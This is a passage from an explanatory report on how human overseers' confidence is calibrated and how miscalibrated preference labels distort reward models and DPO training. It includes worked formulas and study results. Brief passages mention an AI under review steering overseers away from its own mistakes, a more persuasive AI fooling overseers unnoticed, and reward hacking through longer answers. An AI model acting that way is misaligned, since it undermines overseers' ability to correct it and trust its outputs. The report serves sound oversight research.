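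Analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true figure were much too narrow before the course and better afterwards. On true-or-false statements, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, so their average confidence must have fallen by more than four points. Analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence in general without making analysts better at telling when they were right.

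The study had no untrained comparison group, and it compared only average confidence with average accuracy, so it could have missed improvements at particular confidence levels. Even so, a laboratory that had tested only the ranges would have concluded that the course worked. The same course might have worsened the calibration of the debate judges who were underconfident on short-story questions.

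Results from forecasting are more encouraging. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2017 study by Moore and colleagues in which training with feedback improved the calibration of geopolitical forecasts, mainly by reducing overconfidence. Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players are also well calibrated, and both soon find out whether they were right. AI overseers often never find out whether they were right, because laboratories need them most on questions nobody knows the answer to.

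Seeing the right answers may not be enough to fix miscalibrated confidence. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, yet the accuracy of people using the chat assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work. Three of the eight participants did not improve at all. Calibration could still have improved, since this comparison covers only accuracy. Participants saw whether each answer was right, but got no summary of how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues expected that explicit calibration training would have helped, but did not test it.

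*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. If an overseer is 80% sure of a disputed theorem and checks ten answers that all depend on it, either all ten will be right or all ten will be wrong, so 80% confidence will look miscalibrated even if it was reasonable. Feedback from such a batch could lead the overseer to change a reasonable confidence level, so practice questions in calibration training should cover many unrelated problems.

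### Writing down reasons against an answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that a form of confirmation bias makes people overconfident. In their first experiment, volunteers answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option. This made them much better calibrated, although they were still overconfident when they reported confidence of 90% or more.

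In the second experiment, about 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only those who wrote just a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated. Supporting reasons made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of them. Their lack of effect also makes it unlikely that extra effort alone explains the improvement.

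More surprisingly, asking for one reason of each kind did not clearly help. The objections in that group often only qualified the supporting reason, for example by expressing doubt about it. Koriat and colleagues also had another 44 people give their reasons before answering, but that didn't help either. A labelling form that asks overseers for "pros and cons" may therefore achieve less than one that asks only what could be wrong.

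People also found it hard to produce objections. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the objections group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, though the improvement was still significant with them included. An overseer who knows little about a subject will probably find it even harder to think of a good objection to a fluent AI answer.

Objections seem to lower confidence in all answers, rather than mainly in the weakest ones. In the first experiment, people were more confident when they had listed stronger reasons for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56), but their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the reasons they had listed against it. Like the analysts' course, the exercise could therefore worsen the calibration of overseers who are already underconfident.

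In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared this remedy with others. They asked 241 people to predict from a short profile, without AI help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had to say which details favoured the opposite prediction and why their own might be wrong. Another group first practised on 20 extra profiles with feedback on their calibration. Both groups had a lower ECE than a control group given no remedy, but the group that argued against itself found the task more mentally demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in these two groups rated theirs.

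Both groups also made more accurate predictions. Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence even if people report the same confidence as before, so the lower ECE does not show that participants became better judges of their own accuracy. The 20 extra profiles also gave the feedback group practice at the task itself.

A third group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, and its ECE did not clearly improve. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stakes were too low, since ten coins were worth five cents. The payment rule may be a better explanation. As with payment in direct proportion to stated confidence, anyone more than 50% sure could expect to earn the most by betting the maximum, so people had no reason to work out whether they were 60% or 95% sure.

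### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's answer cannot simply adopt it. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study did something similar on their own initiative, asking the assistant for facts and definitions before asking for its view of the whole question. One wrote that this kept them from getting "primed into believing false answers".

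*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that, in one-off decisions, making people commit to an answer first or withholding information for a time reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But the effect depends on the setting. In a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three interventions of this type failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

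Overseers' own confidence also matters more when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. Someone who would switch half the time at one confidence level would switch about 37% of the time one level up and 25% two levels up. Switching less when confident is sensible if confident first answers are usually right, but an overconfident overseer would keep rejecting correct answers, as the trivia teams sometimes did. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people.

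It therefore makes sense to train people's confidence before they commit. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave 57 people the practice session with feedback and 60 others no practice. Everyone then predicted incomes, reported their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with its own confidence, and gave a final answer. Trained people were more accurate both before and after they saw the AI's prediction. They made fewer errors when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, so the training did not clearly reduce the false acceptance that matters most in oversight.

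The likely reason is that trained people more often sided with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This works well on average when both are calibrated, but it fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Trained people made more errors than untrained ones when the AI's confidence was misleading, meaning high on a wrong prediction or low on a right one. Such cases are common even with a well-calibrated AI. In the study's set of 20 predictions, the AI was right on nine of the ten it made with high confidence and six of the ten it made with low confidence, so its confidence was misleading on seven of the 20.

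*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that reflecting on their own confidence did not substantially improve people's decisions about when to follow an AI, but answering questions posed by the AI did. However, an AI that chooses the questions can steer the overseer away from its own mistakes, so this method is riskier when that AI is the one under review.

### Correcting confidence after collection

A laboratory can also adjust overseers' stated confidence without changing how they judge. Experts check a random sample of verdicts, and the laboratory replaces each stated confidence level with the percentage of sampled verdicts at that level that were right. In the example at the start, a laboratory could use this method to learn to read Judge A's "90%" as 80%.

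The checks can be expensive. If the true accuracy at some level is about 80%, it takes roughly 250 checked verdicts to estimate it to within five points either way. A cheaper approach is to fit a smooth curve to all the levels at once, such as

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the stated confidence in a two-option verdict and q is the corrected one. The laboratory has to estimate only a and b. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a report of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%. The curve lowers high reports more than a person who has learned to "be less confident" might, and if b is above 1 it can correct underconfidence too.

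A recalibration curve cannot improve a single overseer's discrimination. It gives the same output to every verdict with the same stated confidence, and if it preserves the order of the confidence levels, the AUC stays the same. But fitting a separate curve to each overseer can improve discrimination across a dataset that pools their verdicts. If one overseer is right 95% of the time when they say "90%" and another is right only 65% of the time, separate curves show that the second overseer's "90%" verdicts are more in need of checking.

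A correction can also expire when the AI changes. Suppose an overseer says "correct, 90% sure" about 60% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability α, the chance that such a verdict is right is

$$\frac{0.6\,\alpha}{0.6\,\alpha + 0.4\,(1-\alpha)}$$

If an AI is right 75% of the time, an answer that an overseer reports "90%" confidence in has an 82% chance of being right, so the laboratory learns to read "90%" as 82%. The same report would mean 97% for a newer AI that is right 95% of the time, and 60% on harder questions that the AI gets right only half the time.

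The laboratory could avoid part of this problem by storing the ratio 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and combining it with each new AI's accuracy. But the ratio holds only while new wrong answers fool the overseer as often as the old ones did. If a more persuasive AI gets the same confident verdict on 60% of its wrong answers, the ratio falls to 1 and the verdict no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The overseer's reports would look no different, so the laboratory would find out only by having experts check a new sample.

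### Using colleagues' labels in place of expert checks

When experts are scarce, agreement between annotators might show whose confidence to trust. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, propose a method for this that works in two steps. The first converts an annotator's stated confidence c in a label into

$$q = \frac{c}{c + (C-1)(1-c)}$$

where C is the number of possible labels. The second adjusts q using the annotator's record:

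$$p = \frac{h\,q}{h\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

Here h is how often the annotator gave a label when a colleague also gave it, and f is how often they gave it when no colleague did. With fewer than three cases to count, the method skips the adjustment.

For example, an annotator sorting tweets into four attitudes to vaccines labels one "pro-vaccine" with 90% confidence. The first step lowers this to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 75%. If the annotator has used that label for 70% of the tweets that colleagues called pro-vaccine and 20% of the others, the second step raises it to 91%. For a less reliable annotator, with rates of 50% and 40%, the second step raises it to only 79%. The method then averages the annotators' corrected probabilities for each tweet.

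The formula is less suitable for overseers who choose only between "correct" and "incorrect". With two labels, the first step changes nothing, and the second raises the confidence of anyone who agrees with colleagues more often than chance. If h is 70% and f is 30%, someone who reports 80% ends up at 90%. The second step counts the person's evidence twice, because their stated confidence already reflects it. If colleagues call half the answers correct, replacing q with 50% gives 70%, which matches this person's record of agreement.

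Wu and colleagues tested the method by training text classifiers on the corrected labels. The classifier's ECE fell slightly on the vaccine tweets, from 0.106 to 0.099, but rose from 0.096 to 0.118 on false COVID-19 claims sorted into ten topics. They attribute the failure to annotators having labelled too few of the same items to estimate each annotator's reliability. The method's first step may also have contributed, since with ten labels it turns a stated 90% into 50%.

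These tests show only indirectly whether the annotators' confidence became more accurate. They would also miss shared mistakes, because several annotators had agreed with high confidence on most of the test items. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable when poor annotators agree. A laboratory could reduce that risk by replacing some of the annotators' labels with expert ones.

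### Pooling several overseers

Suppose four judges each say that an answer is 70% likely to be right. If the answer started at even odds and the judges' errors are independent, the laboratory can multiply their odds:

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^4 \approx 29.6$$

Odds of 29.6 to 1 equal a probability of about 97%. But if all four judges relied on the same clue, the other three add no information and the probability is still 70%.

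Even occasional shared impressions make judges' agreement much weaker evidence. If four judges all follow the same impression on one question in five, which is right 70% of the time, and judge the rest independently with the same accuracy, their unanimous answers are right 83% of the time. That is about as often as when two independent judges agree.

Bowman and colleagues pooled the answers of the four people on each task by multiplying the probabilities they gave to each option. Someone who was guessing, at 25% on a four-option question, had no influence. If two people chose the same option with 80% confidence and the other two guessed, the pooled confidence in that option was 98%.

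| | Accuracy, individuals | Accuracy, pooled | Calibration error, individuals | Calibration error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, alone | 57.2% | 66.0% | 6 | 10 |
| MMLU, with the model | 75.4% | 78.0% | 12 | 18 |
| QuALITY, alone | 48.6% | 50.0% | 17 | 15 |
| QuALITY, with the model | 76.8% | 86.0% | 7 | 11 |

Pooling made answers more accurate in all four cases but made calibration worse in three. With the model's help, 84 of the 100 pooled MMLU answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right. At 99% confidence, about one of the 84 should have been wrong, but 16 were. On QuALITY, 89 answers reached the maximum, and 88% of those were right.

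On MMLU, pooling raised accuracy by 8.8 points when people worked alone but by only 2.6 when they used the model. People working alone may have made different mistakes, while those using the model picked up the same false claims from it. On QuALITY, pooling helped more when people used the model, perhaps because they used it to find different passages in the story. With 100 questions in each condition, chance could explain much of these differences. Still, a laboratory that gives all its overseers the same AI assistant should not assume that their errors are independent.

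The pooled figure can also be recalibrated on checked questions. In the MMLU case, this means reading 99% as 81%. This corrects the average confidence, but 84 of the 100 answers still share the same confidence, and they include most of the errors. Averaging the four probabilities instead of multiplying them would avoid such extreme figures, but it would give 70% in the opening example even if the judges had independent evidence.

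Voting can count all verdicts equally or give more weight to confident ones. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had watched the same debate into 72 groups of three, although the members had not voted together. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by stated confidence, without recalibrating it, gave 45.8% and 65.3%. This was only two more correct groups out of 72 both before and after the debate, and accuracy rose by 19.4 points with either method.

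Much of the gain may come from the arithmetic of majority voting, which magnifies changes in individual accuracy around 50%. The individual judges in these groups improved by about 13 points. For example, if three independent judges each go from 45% to 58% accuracy, their majority goes from 43% to 62%, a rise of about 19 points. The same arithmetic makes voting harmful when most judges are misled, because a majority is then wrong more often than a single judge.

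Adding judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. When Carro and colleagues used copies of one AI model as judges, majority votes were right 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human overseers are less alike than copies of a model, but those with the same training, instructions and assistant may share many errors. Recruiting people with different backgrounds and giving them different sources may therefore improve a pooled verdict more than adding similar judges.

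## How do miscalibrated labels distort a reward model?

A reward model trained on overseers' labels scores many responses that no overseer has seen, so a mistake in the labels can affect its scores on new questions. The kind of mistake determines how much harm it does and whether more data would correct it.

### What is the overseer confident about?

An overseer compares two replies to someone asking for feedback on a poem. Reply A is blunt, reply B is gentle, and the overseer picks A with 95% confidence. If the overseer was asked which reply identifies the poem's metre correctly, 95% is the probability that A does. If they were asked which reply they prefer, 95% can only mean that they expect to stand by the choice on reflection. A developer who wants to please the public might read the same number as the share of people who would prefer A. These meanings can differ a great deal, since an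 overseer may be rightly sure of their own view when only 70% of people share it.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that the right training target depends on whether the developer wants labels to capture the designers' preferences, facts, or community standards. A yes/no target suits annotators who stand in for the designers, because the designers' preferences are fairly uniform and disagreement is mostly noise. It can also suit facts, because if annotators judge independently and are each usually right, their majority is even more likely to be right. A percentage is better for community standards, because the developer wants to know the spread of opinion.

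Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest defining the labels in the annotators' instructions. For example, "slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This removes the ambiguity, but it asks annotators to predict other people's opinions, which they may do less well than reporting their own.

People also need to have a considered view before they can be confident in it. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to the same or very similar material on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, PRISM, 20% of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 17% of ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person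 rated a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems as 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

The researchers examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference the annotator had made up on the spot. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, these proportions don't apply to labels in general. The distinction still matters for training. If a person picks A 75% of the time, a label of 0.75 represents that weak preference well, but no label would suit the person who rated "Hello".

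### From a label to a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a reward r, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r_A - r_B$$

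How often A wins depends only on the gap d. A wins half the time when d is 0, 73% of the time when d is 1, and 95% of the time when d is 3.

A soft label is a training target that is a probability, such as 0.7, instead of a plain yes or no. If q is the soft label for A, the reward model's loss and its slope are

$$L(d) = -q\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr), \qquad L'(d) = \sigma(d) - q$$

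This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, with the reward model as the forecaster. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so the fitted gap is

$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With a plain label for A, q is 1 and the slope is always negative, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. Opposite verdicts on the same or similar comparisons keep the gap finite. If overseers pick A in 70 of 100 such comparisons, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Plain labels therefore record doubt only through disagreement and discard each overseer's own confidence.

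Soft labels can keep that information, but they also pass on errors in it. Suppose the correct probability that A is better than B is 70%, but every overseer picks A and reports 95% confidence. The fitted reward gap between A and B is then 2.94 instead of 0.85.

The next stage of training magnifies the difference. Developers usually train the main model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure that movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give the standard result that the best model under this trade-off multiplies the original probability of each response by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of A against B therefore change by a factor of

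$$e^{d/\beta} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.5, this squares the odds in the label:

| Soft label for A | Reward gap | Factor by which training favours A | Chance of A over B, if equal at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 361 | 99.7% |

With the correct label, the trained model would still produce B about once for every five times it produced A, but with the overconfident label it would almost never produce B. Errors near the top of the scale matter most, because raising a label from 0.95 to 0.99 adds as much to the reward gap as raising it from 0.50 to 0.84. Debate judges' confidence was also least reliable near the top of the scale.

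The same problem arises in direct preference optimization (DPO), which some developers use to skip the reward model and train the main model on the preference labels themselves. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) explains that DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability, multiplied by a constant like β, as its reward. With soft labels and the same constant, the target factor is again 361.

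These figures describe training that reaches its optimum. Real training stops earlier, and a reward model has to fit many comparisons at once, so the changes will usually be less extreme.

### Three errors applied to the same comparisons

The table below shows how different errors would change the reward gaps in three comparisons. In each comparison, A is the better response and B is 200 words longer.

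| Right share for A | Correct gap | 20% of labels flipped at random | Log-odds doubled by overconfidence | Longer response gains 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.81 | −0.59 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 1.69 | −0.15 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 4.39 | 1.20 |

Random label flips shrink the gaps and uniform overconfidence widens them, but both leave A ahead and keep the three gaps in the same order. A bias towards longer responses puts the worse response ahead in two of the three comparisons.

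### Random flips

If overseers record the opposite of their real verdict with probability ε, a share of q becomes

$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q)$$

Every share moves towards one half but stays on the same side of it, as long as ε is below one half. Collecting more labels won't restore the original gap, but it will make the order of the responses more certain. If the laboratory knows ε, it can reverse the formula to recover the original share.

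*How Humans Help LLMs* cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. In its model, careless annotators choose at random, so half of their labels match the careful verdict by chance. For 20% of all labels to be flipped, 40% would have to be careless.

In practice, the rate of flips probably varies. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a model in which the share of correct labels depends on both the annotator's ability and the difference between the responses. Comparisons that are hard to judge will lose more of their reward gap than easy ones. Suppose the better response to a technical question should get 90% of the labels, but 35% of the labels are flipped. The gap shrinks to 0.49, the same as on a question where the better response should get 70% and 20% of the labels are flipped. The better response still gets the higher reward on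 each question, but the reward model no longer reflects that the technical question has a much clearer answer.

Real inconsistency may also bias ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and concluded that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. But random answering could produce the same pattern if consistent annotators rate most of these prompts well above 50, the average of random answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The pattern could also arise because annotators who rate everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model. They could not predict inconsistency from demographic, ideological or psychological traits, so a laboratory would have to repeat some items to identify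 inconsistent annotators.

### Uniform overconfidence

Doubling the log-odds of every label doubles every reward gap. In the formula for the trained model, this has the same effect as halving β, so doubling β would undo it. A lab that chooses β by testing the trained model might correct the problem without knowing that its overseers were overconfident.

Another remedy is to use only the order of the rewards. Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's reward with the share of the original model's responses that score lower. A response that scores higher than 90% of them gets 0.9, however large the gaps between the scores, so this method would completely remove a uniform stretch. They call it reward calibration, although it adjusts the reward model's scores rather than anyone's confidence. They found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what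 the developers intended.

Neither remedy works if overconfidence is uneven. If overseers report 95% whether the right figure is 60% or 90%, the two gaps become identical and no choice of β can separate them. If they are overconfident about medicine but not about cooking, a β that suits one subject will be wrong for the other.

Overconfidence also does less harm when overseers disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, and all of them report 95% confidence in their own choice. The average label for A is then

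$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

The fitted gap is 0.75, close to the correct 0.85. If each person instead reported 70% confidence in their own choice, the average label would be 0.58 and the gap only 0.32. More cautious reports can therefore make the reward model worse when the target is the share of people who prefer A.

Liu and colleagues prove that more detailed labels have a statistical advantage over yes/no ones, provided the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. Plain votes from a representative group meet this condition, even though each vote, read as a probability, would mean complete certainty. Soft labels meet it if everyone, including those who prefer B, estimates the share who would choose A and the errors cancel out. Individual confidence can be well calibrated without meeting the condition, so calibration alone does not guarantee the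 advantage.

Overconfidence is most dangerous when all the overseers make the same choice, as in the worked example. There is then no disagreement to show that the choice is doubtful, so the full error goes into the reward.

### Confidence that rises with length or assertiveness

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists two common style-related errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Style can also bias confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

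Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds that overseers report, whatever the quality of the response. The fitted reward is then

$$r = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{length in words}}{100}$$

The reward model cannot distinguish this from a real preference for length, because both produce the same labels. More data reduces random error in the estimate of 0.5 but does not move it towards zero. The main model can then raise its reward by writing more, which is usually easier than writing better. In the 70% comparison in the table, correct labels would make training favour A by a factor of 5.4. With the bias, training favours the longer, worse response by a factor of about 1.4.

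Asking for confidence can introduce this error into labels that didn't have it. Imagine two equally good responses, one long and one short. Overseers choose each half the time, but they report 90% when they choose the long one and 60% when they choose the short one. Plain labels would give a gap of zero. The average soft label for the long response is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$$

This gives it an advantage of 0.62, although the verdicts themselves were unbiased.

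To remove the length bias, the laboratory has to measure the effect of length directly, for example by collecting confidence on pairs of responses that experts consider equally good, and then subtract that effect from the labels. Recalibrating each annotator separately would not remove the bias, because it treats every "90%" from the same person alike, whether the response was long or short. Ranking the rewards would not help, because their order is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluations that control for length. For fluent errors, it recommends fact-checking and expert labels, because no measure as simple as a word count identifies them.

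### What remains after filtering by confidence

Dropping doubtful labels usually raises average accuracy, but it can leave a worse mixture of errors. In the following invented example, 100 of 1,000 comparisons include a persuasive false answer:

| Comparison and stated confidence | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, high | 600 | 60 |
| Ordinary, low | 300 | 120 |
| Persuasive false answer, high | 80 | 80 |
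| Persuasive false answer, low | 20 | 0 |

Keeping only the high-confidence verdicts raises accuracy from 74% to 79%, but it also raises the share of errors caused by the persuasive answers from 31% to 57%. The filter mainly removes scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out, and keeps the ones that consistently favour the false answers. It also removes every verdict from the 20 overseers who resisted those answers. Those verdicts had limited the reward gap in favour of the false answers to ln(80/20), or 1.39, and without them no label limits how large the gap can grow.

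Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, filtered by agreement instead of stated confidence. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses and rated one as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. For each pair, they kept the three most similar ratings. They dropped 10% of the pairs because those ratings were still too far apart, and another 22% because the average was close to zero, which they interpreted as low confidence. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect.

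Some of this increase was inevitable, because removing ratings that disagree raises agreement whether or not those ratings were mistaken. If three annotators overlook an error and a fourth notices it, this procedure discards the fourth's rating. Dropping close comparisons may also waste useful data. Liu and colleagues found that including some ties improved reward models, even with the total number of training examples held fixed.

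Filtering by confidence has worked well with AI annotators. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used small language models to label a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, then trained larger models on the labels. With the smaller of two pairs of models, the trained model scored 67.7 when it learned from the 30% of labels with the highest confidence, 65.9 with all of them and 64.4 with human labels. With the larger pair, the scores were 71.3, 63.2 and 61.8. But a small model's confidence is a computed probability, and a person's stated confidence may depend on different things, so the same filter could keep different mistakes.

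### Margins, weights and soft labels in practice

Many preference datasets record the strength of a preference, and developers often use strength as a substitute for confidence. The two are different, since someone can be certain that one response is only slightly better than another. Some scales combine them. For example, the lowest grade on the scale in *Llama 2* (2023), a paper on a family of models from Meta, was "negligibly better / unsure".

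Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare three ways to build these grades into the loss:

| Method | Loss when the label favours A | Values, from the strongest grade to the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −ln σ(d) | none |
| Margin | −ln σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −m ln σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d) | q = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

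In each case, the developer chooses the numbers. A soft label of 0.95 may therefore be overconfident even though no overseer ever reported 95%.

Adding a margin to the loss trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between two responses' rewards when the preference is stronger. If 70% of overseers choose A, 30% choose B and all of them use the strongest grade, the fitted gap is about 3.3, compared with 0.85 without a margin. Overseers who exaggerate the strength of their preferences would therefore widen the gaps between rewards. *Llama 2* reported that margins improved accuracy on clearly different responses but pushed the reward scores towards extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished as the data grew.

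The scaled loss gives strong preferences more weight. If 70% of overseers find A slightly better and 30% find B much better, A's total weight is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and B's is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the loss favors B. That may be right if the minority has noticed a serious error, but wrong if B has merely impressed them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 1, 3 and 10, so that one strong preference counts as much as ten slight ones.

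Label smoothing, which *How Humans Help LLMs* lists among the responses to noisy labels, replaces every label of 1 with the same lower number, such as 0.9, regardless of how confident each overseer was. A target of 0.9 limits any reward gap to ln 9, or about 2.2. On average, this changes the target in the same way as flipping 10% of the labels at random. Smoothing protects against extreme rewards, but it further shrinks gaps that noise has already made too small.

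The best of these methods varies between tests. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, Wang and colleagues' reward models scored 91.5 with the plain loss, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with scaling. With models that started from one already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7 respectively. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the plain loss had the highest average score, 93.8. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that on strong preferences, margins alone brought only minor improvements, while margins and soft labels together worked particularly well. It calculated the strength of each preference from the data instead of asking annotators.

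Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the range of reward gaps that each grade represents. Their model divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and fits the boundaries together with the rewards. They trained three language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. Averaged over the twelve results, accuracy was 71.1% for their best method, 69.4% for scaling, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. Their method came first in seven of the twelve. These comparisons did not include the plain loss, so they don't show how much the grades helped.

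The learned boundaries also worked well with miscalibrated grades. Moving labels by one grade hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench, even when every label was moved. Replacing 25% of labels at random did little harm, and replacing 50% still allowed some learning. But the boundaries are the same for all responses, so they can correct for overseers who exaggerate everything but not for those who exaggerate only when a response is long.

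RewardBench also can't detect every distortion, because it counts only how often the better response gets the higher score. Doubling all the rewards would leave the result unchanged. Afsharrad and colleagues did measure the gap between the two rewards when their model ranked responses wrongly. It averaged 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the plain loss. This is encouraging, but if their method produces smaller rewards overall, the gaps would be smaller for right rankings too. A developer could cancel out the part of the difference that comes from overall scale by changing β.

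### Soft labels from people and from models

Better evidence about soft labels comes from tasks other than comparing responses. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked 480 people to identify handwritten and computer-generated digits. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and about six people annotated each image. The researchers chose this format because people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates.

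Earlier studies had compared soft labels with a dataset's original labels, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from correcting mistakes in those labels. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by also training on the new majority label alone. Soft labels still improved accuracy somewhat. On disputed handwritten digits, one type of network was 69.8% accurate with majority labels and 73.7% to 74.7% accurate with soft labels, measured against the original labels. The greater benefit of soft labels was better calibration on images that people disagreed about.

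Counting "unsure" as half a vote instead of a full one made no consistent difference to accuracy. Most of the useful information may therefore have come from which digits people considered possible, not from how sure they said they were. Collins and colleagues viewed stated probabilities more favourably in their image study, but they also selected ambiguous images.

The computer-generated digits already had soft labels from a model. When people labelled the same images, their most common answer differed from the model's for about a third of them. Networks trained on the model's labels learned them easily but did not match human uncertainty. An AI's soft labels are a poor substitute for people's labels in representing human uncertainty, at least for images of this kind.

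With few annotators, soft labels may help very little. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a hate-speech classifier on posts with one to five annotations each. Soft labels improved calibration slightly, but the classifier was still often highly confident about posts on which people disagreed. If 70% of people would call a post hateful, three annotators will all call it hateful 34% of the time, and their labels will then give no sign that other people disagree.

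Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, worked directly with preferences. They trained autoraters, which are language models that judge other models' responses, to predict the share of annotators who would prefer each response. One version learned from 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. Another learned from 50,000 comparisons with one yes/no label each, and earned a reward based on the Brier score. The table shows results for one of the two models they trained:

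| Autorater based on Gemma-2-9B | Mean squared error from the true share | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, using its own probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Same, with one correction applied to all probabilities | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Trained on ten labels per comparison | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Trained on one label per comparison | 0.076 | 0.088 |

Many single labels worked better than a few detailed ones, even though the total number of labels was the same. This fits the theory above, in which disagreement among plain votes conveys doubt, and suggests that a lab can train a calibrated judge without asking anyone for their confidence. A single correction to the untrained model's probabilities gave a slightly lower ECE than either kind of training, but with the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, it did clearly worse than training on single labels.

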